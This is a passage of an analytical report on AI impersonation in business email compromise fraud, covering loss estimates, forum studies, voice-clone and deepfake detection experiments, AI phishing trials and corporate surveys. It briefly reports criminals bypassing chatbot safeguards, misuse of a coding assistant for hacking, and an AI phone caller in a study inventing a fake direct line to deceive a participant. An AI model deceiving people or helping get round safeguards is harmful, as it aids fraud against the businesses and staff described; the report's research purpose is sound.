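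The alleged New York scheme offers a rough check. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) itemizes six thefts. Five were from American organizations and totaled $20.4 million, 64 percent of the itemized amount. If American organizations lost the same share of the full $129 million, the group would have taken about $82 million from them in 20 months, or $49 million a year. That annual figure is 1.6 percent of 2025 BEC losses and more than the $30.3 million lost in all the AI-tagged BEC complaints.

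So the low case is probably too low, though it could still be right. Americans may have lost a smaller part of the money, or lost most of it before 2025. Some victims may have gone straight to an FBI field office and never appeared in the complaint data, in which case their losses are also missing from the BEC total. Prosecutors may also have counted thefts in which the group used only emails and human callers.

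The high case requires about five more groups as successful as this one, or a great many smaller ones, all active in the same year and mostly unnoticed. That isn't impossible, but the middle case needs only one more group of the same size, and a figure between 2 and 5 percent of BEC losses seems the most likely.

None of this applies to AI-written emails, for which no sensible range exists. Clumsy English used to be a warning sign, but chatbots easily remove it, so a large share of BEC emails may now involve AI somewhere. Neither victims nor analysts can identify which ones do. AI-written emails matter less for a company's defenses than cloned voices do, because a call-back check works the same way whoever wrote the email.

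### Incident databases

Systematic data on how often AI-enabled fraud occurs are also scarce outside the FBI's report, partly because victims and institutions are embarrassed to come forward. Some databases instead collect individual incidents, mostly from the news. The best known is probably the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its monthly count of events involving AI-generated content has risen a great deal since 2021.

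That rise is hard to interpret as a measure of fraud because the category includes sexual deepfakes and other fakes unrelated to payments. The count also depends on news coverage, so it has the same bias as the case reports. Such a database can show that a method exists, but not what fraction of frauds use it.

Databases run by vendors need even more care. According to an entry drawn from a Forbes article in the database kept by Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation and deepfake-detection software, BEC losses rose by $250 million in 2025 to more than $3 billion, and voice cloning and deepfake video calls reportedly drove the surge. The size of the increase is about right. But losses in AI-tagged BEC complaints came to $30.3 million, so even if there had been no such losses the year before, they would explain only about an eighth of the increase.

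Voice cloning could account for the whole rise only if the high case above were correct and the method had hardly existed in 2024. But the entry's leading example, the theft from Arup, happened in January 2024. The entry also shows how an old fraud can keep reappearing, because an article about losses in 2025 included the Arup theft and then became an item in a database of incidents.

### What offenders tell each other

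Another approach is to study what criminals write rather than what victims report. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) does this using CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The title names two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person runs a largely automated crime gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code and handle chores, but the business of cybercrime changes little.

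The researchers searched for terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "generative" and "AI" and kept the discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. That left 97,895 threads. Software grouped the threads into 122 topics by similar wording, and the researchers picked out 11 that concerned AI. Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

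They also asked a language model to pick out relevant threads. About 80 percent of its choices did concern AI, but most were long discussions of AI-assisted programming, because the prompt had asked for those. This selection alone would have been badly misleading, since it missed other uses that the random samples showed were far more common on the forums.

The general finding was that AI had changed less than the headlines suggest. Offenders used it most in high-volume, low-profit schemes, such as junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. They mostly used ordinary commercial products. Several sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, but the apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. After late 2024, forum users complained that tricks for bypassing mainstream chatbots' safeguards rarely worked for more than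 a week.

These findings agree with the limited earlier research. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette of 160 threads collected by security companies. The threads were mostly about adopting mainstream AI tools or getting around their safeguards, and the study found very little successful use of products built for crime.

### Voice cloning on the forums

Voice cloning and text-to-speech formed one of the 11 AI topics. The number of threads about it was low and steady throughout the period, and discussion began before ChatGPT was released. Forum members who mentioned cloned voices or deepfake video in fraud against companies were mostly passing on news stories. Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of anyone succeeding at such fraud. They concluded that the activity, whether or not it is significant, is probably confined to more professional groups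 than those that post on open forums.

They did find voice cloning in romance fraud and in a related trade, the sale of sexual images and chat under a false identity. One seller wrote in early 2025 of answering messages with voice notes in a cloned voice, because hearing a voice made customers trust the person behind the account. For customers who wanted more proof, the seller could fake a photograph and, in rare cases, a live video call. (The researchers altered the wording of all quotations to protect the people who wrote them.)

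This is the closest the study comes to the problem a finance department faces. The seller uses the voice to settle a doubt, as the Arup criminals used their video meeting. But the seller's customers had never heard the real person, so the voice only had to sound human and stay consistent. A BEC criminal often has to fool someone who knows the person being impersonated.

The forum members also had doubts, mostly about money. In one thread about AI-generated influencers, a user predicted that if 5,000 people copied the idea, 4,995 would fail, because the software was the easy part and success depended on advertising, fake followers and luck. Others complained that customers now suspect every account of being a bot. Some thought they were losing victims to chatbots, which offer lonely people romantic conversation without a fraudster. Someone advised a seller who worked with a real woman to stress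 that she was real and charge more.

A few users speculated that fraud against companies would go the same way and become saturated, with so many attempts that fewer people remained to be fooled. These users have a stake in the answer, but they were guessing, since they don't seem to commit this kind of fraud themselves.

The study also gives a reason why a better fake voice might not lead to many more thefts. It uses a model from Anderson and colleagues (2021), who compare cybercrime to a start-up company. A new method has to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow, and survive bottlenecks and defenders, until competition sets a limit. Voice cloning lowers a barrier to entry, but it doesn't help with the two hard jobs in BEC, which are learning enough about a company to ask for the right payment and finding accounts through which to move the money.

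### How much the silence proves

The researchers argue that if many forum members were using a method profitably, somebody would be selling tools and tutorials for it. That argument is reasonable and has worked for other crimes, but their own data include an exception. Threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined steadily, which the researchers suggest may reflect success, since people stop asking for help once a method works. Low, flat discussion of voice cloning could mean that few people bother with it, or that those who do need no advice.

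The search terms are another limitation. The researchers' list doesn't include "deepfake", "voice" or "clone", so the search would find a thread about a cloned voice only if somebody in it also used a word such as "AI" or "model". That probably happened often, but not always. The sorting software also left many threads without a topic. In the researchers' test on six forum sections devoted to AI, it failed to place 44 percent of the threads.

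The most serious limitation, which they state themselves, is that anyone can join these forums, and the criminals who steal millions from companies have no need to post there. Some of the trade has probably moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube.

Criminal services have a large market on Telegram, which a study of forums could miss. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) examined 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal communities on the messaging service and found that about 19 percent advertised some kind of infrastructure, such as hosting for criminal websites. A single group posted more than half of those advertisements. The study isn't about AI and gives no figure for voice cloning, but if voice services were as concentrated, a researcher who missed one channel could miss most of the trade.

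The adoption of AI programming tools suggests that a quiet forum can also change quickly. Until the end of 2025, forum members used AI for small coding jobs and argued about whether it was any good. Hughes and colleagues found that from January 2026 members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Skilled users benefited, while beginners mostly complained. These communities are not slow to take up a tool once it works well enough and others have shown them how to use it. A low count of voice-cloning threads in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in 2027.

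### What AI companies and police can observe

AI companies should know more than anyone about criminal use of their products, because they hold records of what customers typed. Hughes and colleagues cite reports by Google in January 2025 and Anthropic in November 2025, and point out that companies generally don't publish the data behind such reports. Anthropic described a cyber-espionage group that used its coding assistant to run common hacking tools at a larger scale. Critics replied that many of the attempts had failed. Without the data, outsiders can't settle such disputes or work out how rare the case was among the company's accounts.

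The Anthropic case concerns hacking, so it reveals little about faked executives. Chatbot makers are unlikely to have much evidence on that subject, because a criminal who clones a voice with another company's software, or with a free program on his own computer, never appears in their records. The company whose software he does use sees a short recording and some text to read aloud, just as it would from an advertising agency. A request to write a confidential email about an acquisition looks equally ordinary.

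Police learn about AI impersonation from victims and seized equipment. International bodies such as Europol and Interpol depend largely on what national forces pass on to them. National forces hear about cases late, and they hear more about thefts than about failed attempts. But they can search a suspect's computer and find the cloning software, which neither a victim nor a forum researcher can do.

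Hughes and colleagues draw on a March 2025 report from CeTAS, a British security research center, which relied on interviews with police and other experts. The report found criminals using AI in fraud, including synthetic audio and video. Hughes and colleagues consider the effect on the scale of the crime still unclear. Such interviews are good evidence that investigators are encountering the method, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because an investigator may well remember three such cases better than three hundred that used plain email.

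Official warnings have the same limit. McDonald Hopkins' *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*, a law firm's note to clients, reports the bureau's warning that criminals now use synthetic voice and video in live calls to pose as executives and officials. It concludes that this kind of fraud is "operational for threat actors, not theoretical". That is correct, but it doesn't show how common the fraud is, since it would be true even at 135 complaints a year.

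### Why the sources disagree

These sources seem to disagree sharply. Vendors and lawyers write about a surge, forum members are unimpressed, the FBI has 135 tagged complaints, and New York prosecutors allege that one group took $129 million. Some of the disagreement comes from incentives, since companies that sell deepfake detection gain from alarm and academics who study hype are quick to find it. More of it comes from definitions. "AI-enabled fraud" can mean a chatbot-written email, a fake investment site or a copy of the chief executive's voice, and only the last is AI impersonation.

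The remaining evidence would make sense if a few professional groups were behind most AI impersonation of executives. Such groups would have no reason to ask for tips on open forums. They would produce few complaints but large losses, which fits the high average loss in the FBI's tagged cases, and they would attract prosecutors. The middle estimate of $91 million could then come from about 17 victims if they lost as much as the six named in New York, or about 400 if they lost the average for tagged BEC complaints.

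The rival explanation is that AI impersonation is already common and victims rarely notice it. The New York case gives this some support. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the group targeted thousands of companies. If 2,000 of them had received a cloned call and one in ten had complained and mentioned AI, the FBI would have 200 AI-tagged complaints about this group, more than all the AI-tagged BEC complaints it received nationwide in 2025. The comparison is loose because most targets probably got only the opening email and many were abroad, but it shows how easily a large campaign can leave little trace in the complaint data.

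The first explanation looks better for now, mainly because Hughes and colleagues found no sellers, tutorials or complaints about sellers for voice fraud against companies. If ordinary fraudsters used the method widely, all three should exist. A thorough search of Telegram could overturn this conclusion.

A better complaint form would help more, because victims can't reliably say whether a voice was synthetic, but they know whether they spoke to the supposed boss by phone or video before they paid. The FBI's definition of BEC includes compromised phone numbers and virtual meetings, but the bureau doesn't publish how many BEC complaints involved either. That number would be an upper limit on AI impersonation by voice or video in those complaints, and its yearly growth would be informative even if no victim mentioned AI.

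## Experiments: whether people detect cloned voices and faces, and whether automated calls work

The amount of AI impersonation missing from the FBI's complaint figures depends largely on how often victims notice a fake. Experiments can't measure that rate, because volunteers are usually listening for something, but they do show how hard fakes are to detect. An employee who takes a call from the boss has to judge whether the voice sounds like the boss, and perhaps also whether a machine is producing it. Researchers usually test these two judgments separately, and the results differ enough that a single "detection rate" is misleading.

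### Does this sound like the person?

In the laboratory experiment closest to a cloned call, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't tell the listeners that some voices were synthetic, and an employee answering the phone doesn't usually expect a synthetic voice either. The median listener judged a clone and its real owner to be the same person 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for two genuine clips of one person. The rate was 11 percent for genuine clips of two different people with similar voices, so the listeners weren't simply answering yes to every pair.

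*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure from a larger test. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone to be the same person as the original 59 percent of the time. When both recordings were genuine and came from the same person on different occasions, listeners heard a match 69 percent of the time, only ten points more often, because people sound different from one recording to the next. At those rates, an employee who hung up whenever a voice didn't seem to match would reject a clone 41 percent of the time and the real boss 31 percent of the time.

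Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices. In 78 percent of trials, they couldn't pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Someone who talks to the boss every day may be better at spotting a clone, as Wiz's employees were with their chief executive's, but nobody seems to have measured how much better.

People do better with video. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants judged whether the speaker in a clip was the person named. They accepted 27 percent of the fakes and rejected 12 percent of the genuine clips.

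Software can also compare voices, and some banks use it to identify customers. But it learns to match recordings to speakers, and a good clone closely matches the speaker it copies. Tang and Groh expect that this software would probably accept clones that human listeners would think were someone else.

### Is this AI? Hits and false alarms

When researchers ask people directly whether a clip is fake, two rates matter. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that they wrongly call fake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged 780 videos between them:

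| | Judged fake | Judged real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 282 | 108 | 390 |
| Genuine videos | 82 | 308 | 390 |

The hit rate was 72 percent (282 of 390), and the false alarm rate was 21 percent (82 of 390). Participants were just as confident about the fakes as about the genuine videos.

Half of these videos were fake, a far higher share than a finance department would normally see. If staff had the same detection and false-alarm rates at work, and one payment call in 1,000 was fake, they would probably catch the fake but would also raise about 210 false alarms. On average, only about one alarm in 290 would be right. Staff would soon stop raising alarms, much as the credit union in the Studco case stopped reading its name warnings.

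Consider calls that make an odd request, with a new account and a demand for secrecy, and assume that half of them are fake. A listener who judged such a call fake would be right 77 percent of the time, but 26 percent of the calls that seemed genuine (108 of 416) would still be fake. Listening can therefore strengthen a suspicion, but a voice that sounds genuine isn't enough to dismiss one.

The results for voices are worse. Barrington and colleagues had a separate group of 300 listeners judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61 percent of the clones but mistook 33 percent of the genuine voices for AI-generated ones.

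Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the largest test of this kind as an online game, with 1,768 players and synthetic speech from 138 systems. Players caught 71 percent of the fakes, compared with 73 percent in a similar game in 2021. They labeled real speech as fake 36 percent of the time, up from 27 percent in the earlier game. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have mainly become more distrustful.

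Greater suspicion alone doesn't quite explain the numbers. Players who had only become more suspicious would have called more clips of both kinds fake, and so would have caught more fakes. These players caught slightly fewer, which suggests that real and synthetic speech have become harder to tell apart. The clips also changed between the two games, which may explain some of the shift. Speech from commercial services, which criminals can easily get, was the hardest to detect, and players caught 61 percent of it.

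Older research supports the same conclusion. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers. According to Müller and Choong's summary, the 86,155 participants were right 55.5 percent of the time across all media and 62 percent for audio, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, found something similar for video. They showed 110 people 40 clips from each of two research collections. Participants were 63 percent accurate on one collection and 60 percent on the other, and they overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points. Both collections are several years old, so newer fakes are probably harder to detect.

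The most alarming result has some of the weakest evidence behind it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on scam scripts instead of neutral sentences, and they were right only 37.5 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the synthetic clips had them too. The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result mostly describes those four voices.

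### Detection software

Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 percent of the time, more than 20 points better than the players. Hashmi and colleagues cite detectors that scored between 87.5 and 97.5 percent on the same videos on which people scored 63 percent.

Other tests have had the opposite result. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people beat every automated method on five-second videos, scoring 93 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But that score came from averaging many people's ratings of each video, so it doesn't show how well one person, such as an accountant on a video call, would do alone. In *Is this real?*, an older pair of studies, individuals also did fairly well on video, while one detector performed close to chance.

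The most likely reason for the disagreement is that detectors do well on fakes like the ones they trained on. In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic speech. The detectors scored perfectly under familiar conditions but did worse than guessing under unfamiliar ones, often marking genuine recordings as fake. Even Müller and Choong's detector fell to 84 percent on one of the newest families of voice models. Müller is affiliated with the vendor Resemble AI, but his paper reports this weakness openly. Criminals can switch to a new voice tool as soon as it comes out, so a detector's score on known fakes is best read as an upper limit on its performance in practice.

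False alarms are a problem for good software too. If a detector is right 94.5 percent of the time on both real and fake calls, and one call in 1,000 is fake, only about one alert in 59 will be correct. Barrington and colleagues add that most detection tools work on finished recordings and that live calls remain difficult. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites evidence that combining human and software judgments improves accuracy, but that misleading software output can push people toward the wrong answer.

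A result from detection software is therefore more useful to a finance department as one of several reasons to hold a payment than as grounds to release one.

### Do people comply with automated calls and messages?

A few trials have measured whether people refuse a caller's request, which is different from whether they detect a fake. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024), an AI system telephoned 240 paid volunteers playing the secretary of a fictitious company and tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct line, all invented for the study. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 American adults heard or read scam calls and reported how they would respond.

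In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers texted with two strangers for a week without knowing that one was an AI. Each stranger then asked them to install a harmless app. The email trials counted clicks on a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 participants, and *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7,741 employees of a German university.

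| Trial | Channel | Complied with the AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Live phone call | 52% | None |
| *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* | Recorded call or transcript | 16.5% (stated response) | Human callers, about the same |
| Gressel and colleagues | Text messages | 46% | Human partners, 18% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalized email | 54% | Human experts, 54%; control emails, 12% |
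| Czybik and colleagues | Personalized email | 10.0% | Human expert, 24.2%; generic emails, 3.7% and 4.1% |

The phone trial used technology that is now dated. The AI caller had a stock voice and often paused for two seconds before replying. When the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82 percent of participants said they had realized it at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, but at least some of the 124 people who gave up the information must have suspected a machine. They may have treated the caller as an ordinary automated service. In the 4,100-person study, which used newer conversational voice models, AI callers were about as persuasive as human ones. Up to 36 percent of participants said they would or might comply when a relative seemed to be in distress.

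Gressel and colleagues' result is striking but uncertain because the sample was small: 46 and 18 percent of 22 people are only ten and four people. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, and the humans had only six hours of training, which is less practice than real criminals have.

The email trials disagree about whether AI can match a skilled person. Heiding and colleagues' 2024 trial averaged about 25 people per group, so two or three more clicks would have changed a group's click rate by about ten percentage points. In Czybik and colleagues' much larger university trial, a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. They used open models on their own machines, and stronger commercial models might close some of the gap.

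They also report that personalization almost tripled the click rate over generic emails, but this probably overstates the effect, because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online. Among employees who did, the generic emails had click rates between 3.3 and 7.6 percent, depending on the group, so personalization may have come closer to doubling the rate.

These trials show that language models can do some of a criminal's research on a company, which voice cloning doesn't help with. That weakens one reason for doubting that AI will change BEC much. Heiding and colleagues' system produced accurate profiles of 88 percent of its targets. But more information didn't lead to more clicks at the university. Employees with the most public information about them were about half as likely to click on a personalized email as those with the least. Public web pages also rarely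 reveal who approves wires or when the boss will be on a plane.

The phone system cost about $0.39 per call, and Czybik and colleagues paid about $0.03 to personalize each email. Even so, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia, who said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI by use. All 34 insiders asked about AI in late 2024 and 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages. Managers left the final request for money to their most experienced people.

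### Training and warnings

Teaching people to recognize fakes helps a little. Hashmi and colleagues told participants after each video whether it was real, then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on one collection of videos and 8.6 on the other. It reached 68 percent on both, even though participants had already seen the answers. Participants improved by catching more fakes; they mistook real videos for fakes as often as before. They also changed their minds on about three videos in ten, sometimes from right to wrong.

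Other attempts to improve detection have done no better. In Mai and colleagues' study, hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand raised listeners' scores from 74 to 76 on the same scale from 50 to 100. In Müller and Choong's game, players were right 67 percent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than 15, though the weaker players may have quit earlier. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled experiments that tried to improve people's detection of faked faces and found an average accuracy of 62 percent. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed such efforts across media and found mixed results.

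Telling people what not to give away seems to work much better than training them to detect fakes, and the instructions don't go out of date when cloned voices improve. Figueiredo and colleagues ran their phone trial in four rounds of 60 people, with increasingly firm instructions. In the first round, the researchers told participants only to act professionally, and 77 percent disclosed the secret. In the last, they listed what a secretary must never reveal and said that the company had already suffered phone scams, and 33 percent disclosed it. The researchers didn't assign people to rounds at random, and those in the last round may have guessed the study's purpose, but the 44-point fall is several times larger than anything detection training has achieved.

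A third of participants still gave up the information minutes after the warning. In a real company, employees might have last been warned six months earlier.

Staff in the university trial got a briefing and training materials a week before the first fake email. The hand-written generic email, which resembled those in earlier training, got 4.1 percent, compared with 5.3 and 7.0 percent for two similar campaigns in 2024. The personalized emails still got 10 percent. Staff may have learned to recognize the usual template and little else, as some companies had with BEC in 2016. BIFOLD, the research institute where two of the authors work, recommends including personalized attacks in training and assuming that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

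According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has found that people who see an incomplete or falsified label of where a recording or video came from distrust even authentic content more than people who see no label. If a company's real video messages sometimes lost their labels in transit, staff might start to doubt genuine messages from their boss.

### Call-back checks and the shortage of field tests

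Officials recommend the call-back check more than any other measure, but no published experiment seems to test it. The nearest evidence is from Figueiredo and colleagues' phone trial. Of the 116 participants who didn't disclose the secret, 48 said they weren't authorized and either offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, rather than refusing or arguing. This probably felt more polite than accusing a stranger of fraud.

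Calling back on a number the caller supplies would not have helped. When one participant asked for a phone number to verify the caller, the AI system immediately gave a made-up direct line.

Researchers have tested email phishing inside real organizations. Besides the university trial, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organizations through a year of training and over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Almost no such field tests exist for voice and video. No published trial appears to have used an executive's cloned voice to call a company's own finance staff, or to have compared offices that require callbacks with offices that don't. Even research on live warnings tends to use recordings. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a simulated scam call in a conference room, some with AI alerts.

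Consent is one reason these experiments are difficult to run. Czybik and colleagues needed approval from data protection officers, the university's administration and its staff committee, and had to warn everyone in advance. A company would have to clone its chief executive's voice or face and deceive its accountants, who might resent it. Companies that run such drills privately have little reason to publish the results.

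### From the laboratory to the finance department

Laboratory detection rates probably overstate how well finance staff would spot a fake. Participants in most of these studies knew that some clips were fake, and about half the clips were. Players of Müller and Choong's game could replay a clip as often as they liked, on their own equipment and with nobody waiting. An accountant hears the voice once, perhaps over a bad line, while someone with authority over her job asks her to hurry. She has often just read an email that seems to confirm the request. Knowing the boss's voice would help her, and so would being able to ask a question that only the real boss could answer, as the Ferrari executive did. But few people ask one unless they are already suspicious, so these advantages probably don't make up for the worse conditions.

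Compliance rates probably overstate how often a call would lead to a payment. The role-playing secretaries had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password, and people who answer a survey about a scam call don't have to send any money. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than wiring $180,000, which may need a second approver. The university also set its spam filter to let the test emails through.

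The trials also omit some of the criminals' advantages. None of them used the cloned voice of a participant's own boss, or backed up the call with a supposed lawyer and documents. A sound estimate would need to account for both effects, and nobody has measured either. The rough figure from the New York indictment, about 1 percent of targeted companies, is probably a better guide than any laboratory rate to how often an approach ends in a payment. However, the fraud may never have reached the stage of a phone call at most of those companies.

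## Surveys, guidance and disclosures: how organizations are preparing for AI impersonation

Nobody has published a field test of the call-back check, but the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American trade body for people who manage companies' cash, has asked its members and other treasury staff whether they use one. It surveyed 465 people in January 2026 about events in 2025 (AFP 2026), and 59 percent of their organizations had annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, sponsored the survey, but AFP's researchers wrote the questions and conclusions.

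### What treasury staff report

Attempted or successful payments fraud affected 76 percent of these organizations. Of those, 74 percent reported business email compromise (BEC) and 7 percent reported a "deepfake attempt". The deepfake group is about 5 percent of all respondents, or roughly 25 people.

AFP's examples of a deepfake attempt include "vishing", which covers any telephone scam, so a few of the 25 may have heard an ordinary human caller. Other respondents may have heard a cloned voice without noticing. Small differences in a question also change the answers a lot. Only 8 percent named fraudulent live calls as a source of fraud, but 30 percent said elsewhere in the survey that fraudulent calls had targeted their organization.

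Nearly all the respondents reported having the standard controls:

| Control | Organizations that have it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 96% | 58% |
| Staff training on fake emails | 96% | 42% |
| Call to the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from an email | 91% | 53% |
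| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Treasury staff rate the telephone call highest and training lowest, which fits the weak results of detection training in experiments. But the 94 percent is of limited use for judging defenses against AI impersonation, because AFP asked about calls to "an authorized contact at the payee organization". Such a call defeats a false supplier but does much less against a false boss, because the payee is then a company the criminals control, such as Northmere Holdings, with no number on file. A call to Ruth would have protected Daniel, and AFP's figure doesn't measure how many companies make that kind of call.

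Senior sign-off has a similar weakness. At Fideuram, the criminals fooled the senior manager. The passcode is the only control in the table that tests the caller directly, and it is by far the least common.

Organizations also don't always use the controls they have. One respondent described an accounts team that received new bank details from a supposed client and called the number in the email to confirm them. The company escaped only because its system failed to save the new details and a later wire bounced. At another organization, a criminal who had taken over a supplier's mailbox sent invoices that passed every approval step, and someone entered the new bank details before the treasury team could confirm them.

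### What British businesses report

AFP's respondents have treasury departments, which most companies don't have. Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the whole country.

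In that survey, 12 percent of businesses reported people impersonating the organization or its staff "in emails or online" during the previous year, down from 17 percent two years earlier. The figure was 47 percent for businesses with at least 250 employees. The wording excludes ordinary phone calls, so a business that received a call using a clone of its chief executive's voice might answer no. The survey also misses impersonation of suppliers, unless respondents counted it as phishing.

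DSIT also asked about 15 rules and controls, none of which is a call-back check. The closest is an agreed process for handling fraudulent emails or websites, which 58 percent of businesses had. Only 19 percent of businesses had run any cyber security training in the past year, compared with 54 percent of businesses the size of Tarn Valley Pumps and 84 percent of large businesses.

Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews with respondents. Most of the organizations weren't aware of any AI-enabled attack on them, though they assumed criminals were using AI. One large travel business described a phone fraud that nearly cost it half a million pounds, in which the criminals had researched one person for twelve months. The account doesn't mention a cloned voice.

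CFOtech UK's *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (2026) reports security specialists' complaints that the official response doesn't match the scale of AI-driven threats. They have a point about the survey's wording, which is out of date now that this fraud is also committed by phone. But a question about AI would have the same weakness as the FBI's AI-related tag, so the survey would do better to ask about impersonation by phone or video, whatever the technology.

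### Why vendor surveys run so high

Surveys of security managers give far larger numbers.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 2,112 British businesses, random sample | Impersonation of the business or its staff, by email or online | 12% |
| AFP | American treasury staff whose organizations met payments fraud | Deepfake attempt, including "vishing" | 7% |
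| Gartner | 302 security leaders in three world regions | Deepfakes used on staff or against automated checks | 62% |
| IRONSCALES | 500 American IT and security managers | Any manipulated media, including doctored emails | 85% |

Most of the gap comes from definitions. *Beyond Detection* (2025), a report by the email security company IRONSCALES, defines deepfake-related incidents to include "basic image alterations and doctored emails". A fake profile picture or an altered document therefore counts. The broad categories of still images and email were also the most common, at 59 percent each. Live video manipulation, which is much closer to AI impersonation, stood at 41 percent.

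Gartner (2025), a research and consulting firm, used a narrower definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, it still combines two different problems, fake calls to employees and attempts to beat face or voice recognition. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* reports that 44 percent of the organizations had encountered a fake voice on a call with an employee and 36 percent a fake face on a video call.

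Those narrower figures are still several times AFP's, probably partly because the surveys questioned different people. Security managers hear about fake job applicants and calls to the IT help desk that treasury staff never hear about. IRONSCALES surveyed only companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, and DSIT's results show that large businesses are targeted much more often.

The reported losses are harder to explain. IRONSCALES found that 55 percent of its respondents' companies had lost money to deepfake or AI voice fraud in a year, with an average loss of more than $280,000. The United States has several thousand companies the size of the respondents' companies. At the reported rate and average loss, 1,000 of them would lose $154 million a year, five times the total losses in AI-tagged BEC complaints to the FBI for 2025. Under-reporting could account for part of the difference, but companies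 would have had to hide these losses from almost everyone, including the FBI team that could have frozen the money.

Respondents' opinions look no more reliable as a measure of preparation. In the IRONSCALES survey, 99 percent were confident in their defenses, although most had reported losing money. In an Osterman Research survey covered by CFOtech US, 60 percent lacked confidence that they could counter deepfakes.

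AFP's figure is the best of these for fraud aimed at payments staff, because its respondents handle the money. The share of large companies that encountered a synthetic voice or face anywhere in the business in 2025 was probably higher than AFP's 8 percent and well below Gartner's 62 percent.

### Naming the risk and acting on it

Public documents offer a check that doesn't depend on a respondent's memory. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say about AI risks. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model sorted the passages into 24 kinds of risk, and people checked every result. The researchers emailed 178 of the companies to invite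 corrections, and 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

Of the 100 largest companies, 29 acknowledged that AI brings a risk of fraud and scams. The researchers estimate that 11 percent of the largest 1,000 did, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The category also includes plagiarism and humiliating fake images, so the share of companies referring to AI impersonation is probably lower.

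The risk appears mostly in the reports of financial and technology companies:

| Sector (100 largest companies) | Companies | Acknowledged AI fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 11 |
| Information | 18 | 8 |
| Computers and electronics | 14 | 5 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 3 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 0 |
| Other manufacturing, mining and construction | 25 | 2 |
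| Other services | 3 | 0 |

Outside finance and information, 10 of 61 companies (16 percent) mentioned AI impersonation, yet its known victims include an energy company, an engineering firm, two hospital systems and a maker of pet food. Banks have another reason to discuss AI fraud, because their customers lose money to it. A bank that writes about protecting customers may not be addressing the risk to its own accounts department.

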